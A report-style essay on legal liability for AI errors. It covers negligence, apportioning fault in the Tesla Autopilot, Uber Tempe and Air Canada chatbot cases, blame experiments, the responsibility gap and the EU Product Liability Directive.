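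Herbosch goes further and argues that reasonable care may call for using AI that only matches human performance, if it makes a service much cheaper. He cites a 2018 Ontario case in which a lawyer could not recover fees for all the time spent on work that AI would have shortened. But that ruling was about costs and does not establish that working without AI is negligent.

A patient making such a claim might rely on a study comparing AI with doctors. Suppose an AI system and a group of physicians diagnosed the same simulated emergency patients by asking questions and ordering tests, and the system was right 80% of the time and the physicians 47%.

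If those results applied to real patients, a hospital without the system would make 330 more wrong diagnoses in every 1,000. A patient could use the totals to prove causation. The physicians were wrong in 53% of cases and the AI in 20%. Even if the physicians also got every case wrong that the AI did, the AI would have been right in 33 of every 53 cases that the physicians got wrong, or 62%, which is more likely than not. Running the system on the patient's own record would be better evidence, but Clyde & Co warns that it may be hard to reconstruct what appropriate use of AI would have produced. The patient would also have to show that the right diagnosis would have led to a better outcome.

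Such a study would not prove that ordinary doctors are careless. Its patients were simulated, and a system can do much worse in a real hospital than in its developer's tests, as Epic's sepsis model did at the University of Michigan. A court also could not use the results to criticise a diagnosis made before they appeared. But results this large would make a local trial much more valuable. A hospital that ignored them for years might be careless for never investigating, even if nobody could say it should have bought the system immediately.

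### Single outputs and conditions of use

Herbosch believes that existing negligence law can handle these cases with modest changes. In medical negligence cases, courts decide whether a doctor took an unacceptable risk; they have never required doctors to save every patient. A developer has to build a reasonably reliable system and tell deployers about its limits. A deployer has to choose a suitable system and supervise it, which includes deciding how many outputs to check and how thoroughly. Choosing a system that explains its outputs well is evidence of care, because staff can catch more errors with the same effort. If nobody can check individual outputs, negligence depends on whether it was reasonable to start using the system and to keep using it.

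This is persuasive where a claimant can name a precaution and estimate its effect. Herbosch accepts that negligence liability alone may not give developers of very complex systems enough reason to improve them. He thinks strict liability is probably the better rule for products such as autonomous vehicles.

Engineers who study system safety, such as Nancy Leveson at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, reach a similar conclusion. They treat accidents as failures to control a whole system of people, machines and procedures, not just as failures of one part. On this view, when an alarm misses a patient, any fault is more likely to lie in the conditions of use, such as the alert threshold, the number of nurses and their instructions for when no alarm sounds.

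Human review is an example of why those conditions matter. In the $2 million example, staff caught 80% of errors, and review is worth its cost on average only if they catch more than 38%. But at an error rate of 0.1%, a reviewer sees about 999 correct decisions for each wrong one, and people are bad at staying alert for something so rare. If a company gives reviewers a few seconds per decision, the review may not work, and it would be unfair to blame the reviewer who missed the error. Herbosch likewise suggests slightly relaxing the standard of care for people who supervise repetitive tasks.

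*Theory of Negligence in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhou, 2026) applies similar reasoning to criminal negligence. Zhou argues that the central question is whether the people who designed and made a system could control its risks and had planned systematic safeguards that were reasonable for the technology of the time.

The system-safety argument can be taken too far. Investigators who look hard enough after an accident will find something wrong with almost any organisation, but a claimant still has to connect the flaw to the injury. A single output also matters when it is plainly wrong. A doctor who follows an AI recommendation to give a hundred times the normal dose cannot put all the blame on the hospital's procedures.

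In the maternity case, the doctor had no such warning. The company could have stated in its manual, at almost no cost, that it had not tested the alarm on maternity patients. The hospital could have run the alarm on ten years of its maternity records, which would contain about 50 sepsis cases. An alarm that misses 10% of such cases would have missed about five of them, and one that misses 30% would have missed about 15.

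Suppose this check would have cost £15,000 and each permanent kidney injury causes a loss of £1 million. If the nurses relied on the alarm instead of their own checks, and the alarm missed 30% of cases compared with the 12% they had missed before, the extension would cause about 0.9 extra misses a year. If one in ten misses leads to a permanent injury, the expected loss is £90,000 a year. Even a one in four chance that this would happen would have justified spending £15,000 on the check within a year, provided the hospital acted on the result. But if the hospital had told nurses to carry on checking as before, and they had done so, the alarm could hardly have made patients worse off, and the case against the hospital would be much weaker.

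## Dividing responsibility among developer, deployer and operator

If a court finds that both the company and the hospital were careless, it still has to decide how much each should pay and whether the doctor should share the cost.

### How courts divide a loss

Suppose a judge values the patient's injury at £1 million and assigns 50% of the responsibility to the company, 40% to the hospital and 10% to the doctor. Under joint and several liability, the patient can collect the full £1 million from any of them, and whoever pays can then recover the others' shares. If the company is bankrupt, the hospital and the doctor have to cover its half. Under several liability, each party owes only its own share, so the company's bankruptcy costs the patient £500,000. England generally applies joint and several liability when several parties cause the same damage. American states differ, and Florida has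 largely adopted several liability.

English judges set each party's share of responsibility by considering how much its conduct contributed to the harm and how far it fell below the required standard. They weigh the same two things when the injured person was partly at fault, and the results can vary widely. In *Jackson v Murray* (2015), a 13-year-old girl stepped out from behind a school minibus in Scotland and was hit by a speeding car. The trial judge put her share at 90%, the appeal court at 70%, and the UK Supreme Court at 50%, with two of its five judges dissenting. Judges are unlikely to agree more closely in an AI case, since the parties may also dispute how often the system failed.

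The doctor would probably pay nothing in practice, because an employer is normally liable for its employees' negligence at work. But the hospital can't take the doctor's place before a professional regulator or a criminal court, so an operator who pays nothing can still lose their licence or be convicted.

### Why the operator attracts blame

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares human operators to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. When an automated system fails, its operator can take the moral and legal blame, even if they had little control over what the system did. This protects the technology and the organisations behind it.

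Elish's examples include the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open and let coolant escape, but a light on the control panel showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. The operators thought the valve had closed and cut back the emergency cooling. Another is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing 228 people. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and pilots who had little practice in flying by hand at high altitude stalled the aircraft. The operators made mistakes in both cases, but other people had designed the plant's display and decided how much practice the pilots would get.

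An operator's mistake is usually the last event before the harm and the easiest to describe. A video may show a driver looking at a phone, but not the design team that spent several months deciding how long a warning should last. Organisations also write instructions that make the operator responsible for supervising everything, so investigators can point to a rule the operator broke.

However, an operator who knew about a danger and could have prevented the harm is partly at fault, whatever the organisation's motives for pointing this out. Elish describes a tendency in how people assign blame, but this doesn't show that any particular operator was innocent. The earlier point that a duty must be achievable helps separate the cases. The doctor in the hospital had no sign that the silent alarm was wrong. A driver who knows that a car doesn't stop at stop signs, and looks at the floor while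 approaching one, has much less of an excuse. The hard cases are in between, where the operator could have intervened but the system made it difficult to stay attentive.

### *Benavides v. Tesla*

One such case led to the first federal jury verdict on a fatal crash involving Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Model S home to Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot steering and controlling the speed. The car industry classes Autopilot as a Level 2 system, which means the driver has to watch the road the whole time.

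McGee was trying to book a flight by phone while driving when he dropped the phone and bent down to find it, according to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*. The car went through a stop sign at a T-junction at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck two people standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was severely injured. Her family and Angulo settled with McGee and sued Tesla.

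The evidence against McGee was strong. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) records that Autopilot limited the car to 45 mph on that road, but McGee overrode the limit with the accelerator. About 66 seconds before the crash, the dashboard warned him that the cruise control would not brake while he pressed the accelerator. He accepted that if he had looked up, he would have had a clear view of the junction for at least 1,000 feet, which is 11 seconds at 62 mph. He also knew that the car didn't stop at stop signs, though he believed it would stop for a parked car.

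But Tesla had reason to expect this kind of behaviour, including from McGee. Its manual restricted Autosteer, the steering part of Autopilot, to highways and limited-access roads with a fully attentive driver, but Tesla let drivers switch it on along two-lane county roads like this one. In the three months he had owned the car, McGee had ignored so many warnings to pay attention that Autopilot had locked him out 23 times. Each "strikeout" lasted only until he put the car in park and back into drive. He had already had one on the final journey and was one warning chime away from another. Tesla had recorded all this but had not significantly restricted his use of the system.

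The plaintiffs relied mainly on two theories of defective design. The first was that Tesla should have prevented drivers from using Autopilot on roads it was not designed for, for example by using the car's location to switch it off (geofencing). The second was that Tesla did too little to keep drivers attentive. Tesla checked for hands on the steering wheel, but some owners defeated the check by wedging an orange or a water bottle into the wheel, and drivers could cancel a strikeout in seconds. The plaintiffs also argued that Tesla's warnings were inadequate and that the car should have braked for obstacles outside its lane. The car's sensors had detected the stop sign, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, but the car gave no audible warning and did not apply the emergency brakes.

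In August 2025, the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. Singleton Schreiber, the plaintiffs' law firm, gives the jury's valuations before that split:

| | Jury's valuation | Tesla's share |
|---|---|---|
| Benavides's death | $59m | $19.47m |
| Angulo's injuries | $70m | $23.1m |
| Total compensation | $129m | $42.57m |
| Punitive damages, against Tesla only | $200m | $200m |
| Total payable by Tesla | | $242.57m |

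The 33% is a share of responsibility, not the probability that Autopilot caused the crash. Before dividing responsibility, the jury had to find it more likely than not that a defect in the car contributed to Benavides's death and Angulo's injuries. A court can therefore be confident that a party helped cause a harm and still assign it a small share of the responsibility.

In most states, a driver who was 67% responsible for a crash and sued over their own injuries would collect nothing from a manufacturer responsible for the same 33%, as Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* points out. Most people who die in Autopilot crashes are drivers. A manufacturer can therefore expect to pay much less for a defect that harms its users than for one that harms bystanders, even if its share of fault is the same.

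### The dispute over the verdict

In February 2026, Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict. She held that the evidence "more than supports" it and that Tesla had raised no new arguments, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Tesla has appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court.

Tesla's main argument is that McGee alone caused the crash. In its motion after the trial, Tesla (2025) said that no car in 2019 would have stopped while its driver was pressing the accelerator. It also called the plaintiffs' experts speculative. Before trial, the experts had conceded that restricting Autopilot to suitable roads would not have stopped McGee from accelerating, that he might have reached for his phone anyway, and that other drivers had run the same stop sign without Autopilot.

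Tesla's supporters add that the verdict will discourage safety improvements. The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) argues that geofencing, cameras to monitor drivers and braking for hazards outside the lane were not industry custom in 2019, so ordinary buyers would not have expected them. More sensitive brakes might also stop the car for hazards that aren't there and cause a rear-end collision. The Chamber points out that the plaintiffs claimed this car needed these features only because it had Autopilot, so Tesla might have avoided liability by offering no driver assistance.

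The plaintiffs accept that McGee was at fault. Their lead trial lawyer, Brett Schreiber, called the crash "a case of shared responsibility" in which Autopilot and Tesla's claims about it played an integral part, Electrek reports. In their view, Tesla sold a system that encouraged drivers to relax, then failed to control the resulting danger. Two years before the crash, federal accident investigators had recommended that six carmakers, including Tesla, limit such systems to the conditions they were designed for and do more to detect inattentive drivers. Tesla did not respond. It contends that the road safety regulator rejected the recommendations, but the letter it cites is from June 2020, more than a year after the crash.

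The Chamber's argument about custom is strongest on braking. It is weaker on the plaintiffs' two main theories, because General Motors had been selling Super Cruise since 2017, and that system worked only on mapped highways and used a camera to check that the driver was watching the road. The argument is weakest on the strikeouts, because Tesla was already counting them and could have made a lockout last longer with little more than a software change. It is difficult to prove that a longer lockout would have helped. One of the plaintiffs' experts, Mary Cummings, thought a later Tesla recall that suspended repeat offenders would probably have prevented the crash. But it would have done so only if McGee drove more carefully without Autopilot, and nobody can test that by rerunning his behaviour, as they could with a model.

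The two sides also disagree about the cap on punitive damages, which are meant to punish the defendant rather than compensate anyone. Florida normally caps them at three times the compensation. Tesla and its supporters calculate the cap from Tesla's own share of $42.57 million, which would limit the award to $127.71 million. Judge Bloom used the full $129 million in compensation, which puts the $200 million award well within the cap. The Chamber argues that her method leads to absurd results, because a defendant only 1% responsible for a $1 million injury would owe $10,000 in compensation but could face $3 million in punitive damages.

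The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a free-enterprise law group, argues that Tesla should owe no punitive damages because it followed industry standards, tried to reduce misuse and was not mainly at fault. It relies on *Tesla v. Banner* (2025), in which a Florida appeal court rejected punitive damages over another Autopilot crash. *Benavides v. Tesla*, by the defence law firm WSHB, explains that Judge Bloom had let the jury consider punitive damages because Tesla's marketing, together with its design choices and warnings, could show that it consciously disregarded known risks. A Tesla commercial had said of the person in the driver's seat, "He is not doing anything." There was no evidence that McGee saw the commercial, so it does little to explain why he looked away and is more relevant to what Tesla was willing to let drivers believe.

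Florida, Alabama and Georgia filed a brief supporting Tesla in July 2026. *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*, an Electrek article critical of Tesla, also reports that the trial judge sanctioned the company in October 2025 for "willful" violations, after a researcher recovered crash data that Tesla had told the plaintiffs did not exist. Tesla had argued that evidence about its handling of the data was irrelevant to the crash and prejudiced the jury.

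Few other juries have had the chance to divide responsibility in this way, because Tesla usually settles. In September 2026 it settled a case about a Model S on Autopilot that hit a fire engine in California in 2023, killing the driver and badly injuring his brother, according to 凤凰网's *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (2026).

### The Uber crash in Tempe

McGee owned his car, so there was no separate deployer between him and its developer. In Tempe, Arizona, on the night of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road away from any crossing. Uber was both developer and deployer, and the operator, Rafaela Vasquez, worked for Uber and was there to take over if the system failed.

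The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal accident investigator, found that the system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never identified her as a pedestrian. It classified her first as a vehicle, then switched repeatedly between "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle". After each change, it predicted her path without using her earlier positions, so it failed to recognise that she was steadily crossing in front of the car. Uber had also not designed the system to account for pedestrians away from crossings.

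The system detected that a collision was imminent 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before braking in such situations, because it raised so many false alarms that sudden braking could be dangerous. The operator was supposed to act in the meantime, but the system did not alert her until 0.2 seconds before impact. Uber also disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking whenever its own system was driving.

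Vasquez had been looking down towards her phone, which was streaming a television programme, and looked up only about a second before the crash. The NTSB named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It also found that Uber's poor safety culture had contributed, through weak risk assessment and supervision of operators, and too little protection against the inattention that automation encourages. A few months earlier, Uber had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. It had cameras facing the operators but rarely checked the recordings.

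In March 2019, a county prosecutor announced that there was no basis for holding Uber criminally liable, without explaining the conclusion in detail. Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' supervised probation. One likely reason for the difference is that the case against her rested on one person's conduct over a few minutes, which video and streaming records documented. Uber's decisions about the one-second delay, the second operator and the unwatched recordings may have involved many people, none of whom had acted badly enough to commit a crime.

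The outcome fits Elish's account, but Vasquez was partly responsible. Uber employed her specifically to watch the road, and she had several seconds in which to see Herzberg. Criminal law has no equivalent of a 33% share. A prosecutor decides separately whether to charge each party, so the operator can be the only one charged even when the company contributed substantially to the death. Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family soon after the crash, so no civil jury divided the responsibility either.

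### When the deployer answers: *Moffatt v. Air Canada*

A deployer has a much weaker case for passing on the blame when its AI system deals directly with customers, without an operator. After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It replied that he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduction within 90 days. He bought the flights, but the airline refused to refund the difference because its policy did not cover travel already completed. The chatbot's reply had linked to a page that stated this policy.

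Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. In February 2024, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims online, called this "a remarkable submission" because the argument treated the chatbot as a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal held the airline responsible for everything on its website, whether it came from a chatbot or an ordinary page. It saw no reason why the customer, Moffatt, should have known that one part of the site was more accurate than another. It found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to ensure the chatbot was accurate, and awarded him C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

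The tribunal reached this result without asking how the chatbot worked or how often it was wrong. The chatbot's opacity did not prevent a finding of liability, because Air Canada could have compared its answers with the airline's written policy. Moffatt won because he had relied on a careless statement and lost money. His claim did not depend on treating the chatbot's answer as a promise, the argument that failed for the claimant in Hangzhou.

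The decision doesn't bind other courts, and Air Canada offered little evidence in its defence. It also leaves open how the airline and the chatbot's developer should share the cost, which would depend mainly on their contract. But it is a sensible starting point for customers, who can't know which supplier made the error and have dealt only with the deployer.

### Experiments on blame

*Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (Bernstein et al., NEJM AI, 2025) tested how ordinary people assign blame when a professional and an AI system are both involved. American adults acted as jurors in an invented lawsuit against a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed (652 participants) or a cancer (682 participants). Each participant read one of five versions of the case and decided whether the radiologist had met the duty of care. A "no" counted as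 siding with the patient.

| What participants read about the brain bleed | Share siding with the patient |
|---|---|
| The radiologist used no AI | 56% |
| The AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| The AI also missed it, and is wrong about 1% of the scans it calls clear | 34% |
| The AI found the bleed | 73% |
| The AI found it, and half of its positive findings are false | 49% |

With about 130 people in each group, the small difference between the first two rows could easily be chance, but the larger differences are less likely to be. Participants sided with the patient much more often when the AI had contradicted the radiologist, but telling them about false alarms removed most of that effect. Similarly, in the cancer case, 79% sided with the patient when the AI found the disease, compared with 64% when the AI missed it. But telling participants about false alarms lowered the 79% only to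 73%, a difference that could be chance.

Defence lawyers therefore have good reason to present the AI's error rate, but jurors may misunderstand it. If half of the AI's positive findings are false, a scan it has marked has a 50% chance of a bleed, compared with about 1% in this example for a scan it has not marked. That difference is a strong reason to look again at a marked scan. Participants may instead have understood the error rate to mean that the AI was no better than a coin toss and concluded that the radiologist was right to ignore it.

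An earlier experiment suggests that following an AI system's advice does not always protect a doctor. For *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer gave each of 2,000 American adults one of four stories in which a doctor's treatment decision harmed a patient. The AI recommended either standard or non-standard care, and the doctor either accepted or rejected the advice. Accepting advice to provide standard care reduced the doctor's apparent liability, but rejecting advice to provide non-standard care gave no similar protection.

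In *Drivers Are Blamed More than Their Automated Cars when Both Make Mistakes* (2020), Awad and colleagues tested a situation closer to the Tesla and Uber cases. Participants read about a pedestrian killed by a car that a person and a machine controlled together. When only the person or only the machine made an error, participants mostly blamed the one that made it. When both made errors, participants blamed the machine less. Elish's account would predict this pattern, and Awad and colleagues warned that juries might be too lenient on faulty automation.

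The *Benavides* verdict only partly supports that warning. The jury gave McGee twice Tesla's share of the responsibility, but it also ordered Tesla to pay $200 million in punitive damages. Jurors hear weeks of evidence about a company's decisions and deliberate together, whereas participants in these studies read a short description and answer alone. The experiments are therefore better evidence of which facts influence people than of how a trial would end.

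### Degrees of responsibility and blame

Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, offer a way to calculate both for people who contribute to the same outcome. They start from a model of which events cause which. If a party's action was not a cause of the outcome, its degree of responsibility is 0. If it was, then

degree of responsibility = 1 ÷ (*k* + 1)

where *k* is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on that party's action alone. Suppose a candidate wins an election by 11 votes to 0. Five other voters would have to switch before any one voter could decide the result, so each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/6. If the candidate wins by 6 to 5, any of the six could have changed the result, and each has a degree of 1.

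The same method applies to the earlier example of three hospital delays, none of which passes the "but for" test. If one delay had not happened, preventing either of the others would have saved the kidneys, so each delay has *k* = 1 and a degree of responsibility of 1/2.

Degree of blame takes account of what a party believed before acting. It is the party's expected degree of responsibility, averaged over all the situations it thought possible:

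degree of blame = sum of (probability of each situation × degree of responsibility in that situation)

Chockler and Halpern illustrate the difference between responsibility and blame with a firing squad of ten marksmen, only one of whom has a live bullet. None of them knows who has it. The marksman with the live bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 for the death and the other nine have 0, but all ten have the same degree of blame, 1/10.

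In a variant of the hospital case, the company has secretly tested its alarm on maternity patients and found that it misses 30% of those with sepsis. It tells the hospital only about the 10% miss rate on general wards, and the doctor has read on a poster that the rate is 5%. The alarm misses a patient, who suffers kidney damage. The company could have prevented this by blocking the alarm's use in maternity, the hospital by keeping the nurses' own checks, and the doctor by visiting the patient. Since any one of these precautions would have been enough, each party has a degree of responsibility of 1.

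The company, the hospital and the doctor are to blame to different degrees. The company and the hospital each thought there was a 50% chance that someone else would catch a missed case, while the doctor knew that nobody else was checking.

| Party | Miss rate it believed | Chance it gave that nobody else would catch a miss | Degree of blame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company | 30% | 50% | 0.15 |
| Hospital | 10% | 50% | 0.05 |
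| Doctor | 5% | 100% | 0.05 |

These numbers are not shares, so they need not add up to 1. If a court divided the damages in proportion to them, the company would pay 60% and the hospital and the doctor 20% each.

Used this way, the formula assigns less blame to a party that underestimates the risk. The hospital's degree of blame is a third of the company's only because the hospital believed the 10% figure. Chockler and Halpern recognise that a court may care more about what a party should have believed than what it did believe. If the hospital could have learned the true rate by asking the company for its maternity results, its degree of blame rises to 30% × 50% = 0.15. The division then becomes about 43% each for the company and the hospital and 14% for the doctor.

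The formula also ignores the burden of taking precautions. The doctor's degree of blame would be 0.05 whether visiting the patient took five minutes or meant leaving another patient in danger. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner added this burden to a related definition in 2018, which brings it closer to Learned Hand's test.

The result also depends on which choices the model includes. If the doctor had 40 patients that night and could not have reached this one in time, the visit was not an option, and the doctor's degree of responsibility falls to 0. If the model includes the visit but leaves out the hospital's decision to have only one doctor on duty, the calculation will assign responsibility to the doctor and none to the managers who made the visit impossible.

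## Compensating for errors that were nobody's fault

If the company, the hospital and the doctor all took reasonable care and the alarm still missed the patient, a court has no fault to divide among them, and under English negligence law the patient bears the loss. Some philosophers expect AI to make such cases common, because they think nobody can fairly be held responsible for what a learning machine does.

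### The responsibility gap

In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias, then at the University of Kassel, argued roughly as follows:

1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they have enough control over it. They must know the relevant facts and be able to choose between alternatives.
2. The maker of an ordinary machine specifies how it will behave, which gives the operator control. Someone who burns down their house with an ordinary candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, its maker is.
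3. A learning machine can change its own rules during use, and nobody can read those rules in a neural network. Neither the maker nor the operator can therefore predict what it will do.
4. Without that ability, neither has enough control to be responsible for what it does.
5. Society must either give up such machines, which Matthias thinks unrealistic, or accept that nobody is responsible for some of the harm they cause.

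Matthias gives the example of a lift that learns an office tower's traffic patterns. It leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, who then misses a meeting at great expense. The maker could not have predicted this, because the lift had adjusted itself to the building. Matthias adds that a machine that learns by trial and error in use will inevitably make some errors.

The claim that nobody can predict such machines is too strong for many current systems. A typical language model's weights stay fixed between updates, so its developer decides when they change. The developer also doesn't need to predict individual outputs to foresee the kinds of errors that will occur. In another of Matthias's examples, the makers of a program that looks for lung cancer chose to accept more false alarms so that it would very rarely miss a cancer, although they could not know which patients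 would get a false alarm. Matthias also concedes that the lift's maker might be responsible for selling it without a proper warning.

### Replies to the argument

Even if nobody could have predicted an error, someone may be to blame for using a system that nobody could predict. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci give the example of a military commander who sends a system they know is unpredictable on a mission in which it unlawfully kills civilians. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci would also blame a manager who put a car on public roads knowing that nobody could adequately predict its behaviour. They are less sure about engineers, who usually have less say in such decisions.

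But it can be reasonable to use an unpredictable system. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss a 2016 argument by Simpson and Müller, who point out that bridges occasionally collapse without anyone being culpable. Society accepts this if everyone took reasonable precautions. Simpson and Müller would accept the same for AI if it reduced the overall risk, kept the risk to each person to a minimum and failed as rarely as the technology allowed.

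Santoni de Sio and Mecacci object that people broadly know which precautions are reasonable for a bridge but disagree about which are reasonable for AI. They also worry that engineers would set the acceptable failure rate and then honestly conclude that nobody was to blame. This is a good reason not to let engineers set the standard, but it does not show that courts and regulators cannot.

Matthias's conclusion also covers several problems that need different remedies. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci add two gaps to the ones in culpability and everyday accountability mentioned earlier, which makes four:

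| Gap | How it might appear in the hospital case |
|---|---|
| Culpability | Everyone has a good excuse, so nobody deserves blame |
| Moral accountability | The doctor cannot explain to the patient why the alarm stayed silent |
| Public accountability | A public hospital cannot explain its decisions to citizens, because only a private company understands the system |
| Active responsibility | Engineers or managers do not see it as their job to prevent such harm, or lack the training to do so |

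Large organisations created gaps in culpability long before learning machines did, because many people each contributed a little to the harm. A more explainable alarm might help the doctor, and training might help the managers, but neither would compensate the patient.

In *AI and Responsibility* (2024), Kiener argues that AI creates too many responsible people, not too few. The argument starts with the philosopher Bernard Williams's case of a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. It would be callous of the driver to dismiss this as bad luck that had nothing to do with him. He owes the parents an answer, which might include his account of what happened, an assurance that he took care, and an apology. Kiener concludes that people are answerable for a harm if they caused or contributed to it and had an obligation to guard against that kind of harm, even if they were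 not at fault and did not foresee it.

Many people meet that condition when an AI system causes harm. In one of Kiener's examples, Carol designs a self-driving car's software to speed up when the road looks clear, but the software sometimes mistakes a brief gap in fog for a clear road. Dan, the owner, fits fuel-efficient tyres that grip less well in the wet. One foggy day, the two choices combine to cause a crash that neither would have caused alone. Carol and Dan are both answerable, and in a realistic case the testers, designers and safety consultants would be too.

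When many people are answerable for an error, it is impractical to demand answers from all of them and unjust to single out a few arbitrarily. Kiener suggests that someone in a suitable position could volunteer. The hospital's chief executive, for example, could agree to answer to the patient without admitting blame. Kiener and the philosopher David Enoch had both argued earlier that people can take responsibility by declaring that they do, but critics found it odd that a declaration could create responsibility from nothing. Kiener now answers that the volunteer was already answerable, and the declaration lets others single that person out without injustice.

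One objection is that being answerable for harm is much less than being to blame for it, so a gap in blame remains. Kiener replies that if people reliably answered for the harm they caused, it is unclear why anyone would also need to be to blame. One possible reason is that the prospect of blame makes people more careful. A more practical limitation of answerability is that an explanation does not cover the cost of the patient's treatment.

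These replies depend to different degrees on what people knew. The commander and the manager are to blame only if they knew, or should have found out, that their systems were unpredictable. Simpson and Müller's argument works only if someone knows the failure rate well enough to judge that it is as low as possible. Kiener's answerability applies even if nobody suspected a problem, and anyone in a suitable position can take responsibility whatever they knew. Few developers or deployers could now claim they didn't know that learned systems make unpredictable errors, so the gap in blame is probably narrower than it was in 2004. The gap remains when a party knew of the general risk and took every reasonable precaution, but the system failed in a way nobody had anticipated.

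### The case for and against strict liability

Matthias mostly treats moral responsibility and legal liability together, but the law can make a party pay without blaming it, as lawmakers have done for defective products. The preamble to the European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) on such products calls liability without fault "the sole means of adequately addressing the problem of fair apportionment of risk".

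The case for strict liability is strongest when reasonable care cannot remove the risk. Suppose a company's alarm monitors 100,000 patients a year and, even after every worthwhile precaution, causes ten injuries costing £1 million each. Under negligence, the ten injured patients bear the £10 million cost. Under strict liability, the company pays and can recover the money by charging £100 more for each patient monitored, so everyone who benefits from the alarm shares the cost of the injuries.

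Strict liability can also encourage precautions that no claimant or court would have identified, because a company that pays for every injury has a reason to take any precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents. The company also gains much less from ignorance. In the earlier maternity test example, staying ignorant was cheaper for the company. If it had to pay for all the harm, not testing would cost it £800,000 on average and testing £500,000, so it would test.

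Strict liability can discourage a product that makes people safer. Suppose nurses alone would miss 120 of 1,000 sepsis patients and an alarm that replaces their checks would miss 100. If one miss in ten causes a £1 million injury, the alarm reduces the loss from £12 million to £10 million. Under strict liability, the alarm's maker would owe all £10 million, while a hospital that relied on nurses would pay only for injuries caused by carelessness. The maker might withdraw the alarm even though it prevents two injuries.

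Performance uncertainty makes this worse. If the company knows only that the miss rate is between 7% and 15%, it could owe between £7 million and £15 million for those 1,000 patients. A large company could set aside £15 million, but a small one might not be able to. The Chinese courts that chose fault liability were similarly concerned about innovation.

Strict liability for the developer can also weaken other people's incentives to prevent harm. Suppose checks by nurses cost a hospital £100,000 a year and prevent £300,000 of harm. If injured patients always claim from the developer and nobody claims against the hospital, the hospital saves £100,000 by dropping the checks. The usual remedies are to let the developer recover part of the cost from a careless hospital and to reduce the compensation of careless claimants.

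The objection about safer products is the most serious, but it applies to liability for every error. Most product liability laws require a defect, so a company does not have to pay just because a reasonably safe product failed.

### The EU's Product Liability Directive

The EU has had strict liability for defective products since 1985. Its revised rules, in *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, cover products that reach the EU market, or first enter service there, after 8 December 2026. The original text said "after 9 December", which the *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* corrected. Member states must write the rules into national law and generally cannot make them stricter or more lenient. The directive does not apply in England.

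The Directive expressly covers software, including AI systems that customers use over the internet. Both the developer and a company that puts its own name on someone else's system count as manufacturers. A hospital that only uses an alarm is not liable under the Directive. It could become liable as a manufacturer if it substantially modified the alarm, for instance by retraining it, without the company's consent and then put it into service. Switching the alarm on in maternity would probably not count as a substantial modification, because the software would be the same.

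Free and open-source software falls outside the Directive if its developers supply it non-commercially, but a company that builds such software into a commercial product is liable for its defects. The recitals, which help courts interpret the articles, also exclude mere information, such as the contents of an e-book. Lawyers may therefore argue over whether a chatbot's dangerous medical advice is a software defect or only information.

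Under the Directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider, among other things, how people will foreseeably use the product, whether it can continue to learn, and, if its purpose is to prevent damage, whether it failed to do so. The recitals' example of a product with that purpose is a smoke alarm, and a sepsis alarm is similar. A warning cannot make an unsafe product safe, but a product is not defective merely because a better one exists.

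The recitals also rule out the excuse that manufacturers could take from Matthias's argument. A manufacturer that designs a product "with the ability to develop unexpected behaviour" remains liable if that behaviour causes harm. The claimant still has to prove a defect, so a surprising output isn't enough by itself, and one missed patient is weak evidence of a defect. But once a claimant has proved that one product is defective, a court may treat others from the same production series as defective too. Since every copy of a software version is the same, one successful claim could help many other patients.

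Manufacturers can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the product reached the market. They cannot use this defence for defects caused by their own software updates, by machine learning under their control, or by a failure to supply updates needed for safety. A manufacturer keeps control as long as it can supply updates. The exception for missing updates does not apply if the owner failed to install an update that the manufacturer supplied.

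A claimant who presents enough evidence to make a claim plausible can ask the court to order disclosure. The company may then have to compile documents that did not exist before, and present technical evidence in an understandable form. Courts have to keep requests proportionate and protect trade secrets. The claimant must still prove the damage, the defect and the link between them, but can rely on several presumptions:

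| What has happened | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The company failed to disclose relevant evidence as the court required | A defect |
| The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage, such as a rule that it must keep logs | A defect |
| An obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the damage | A defect |
| The product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect | Causation |
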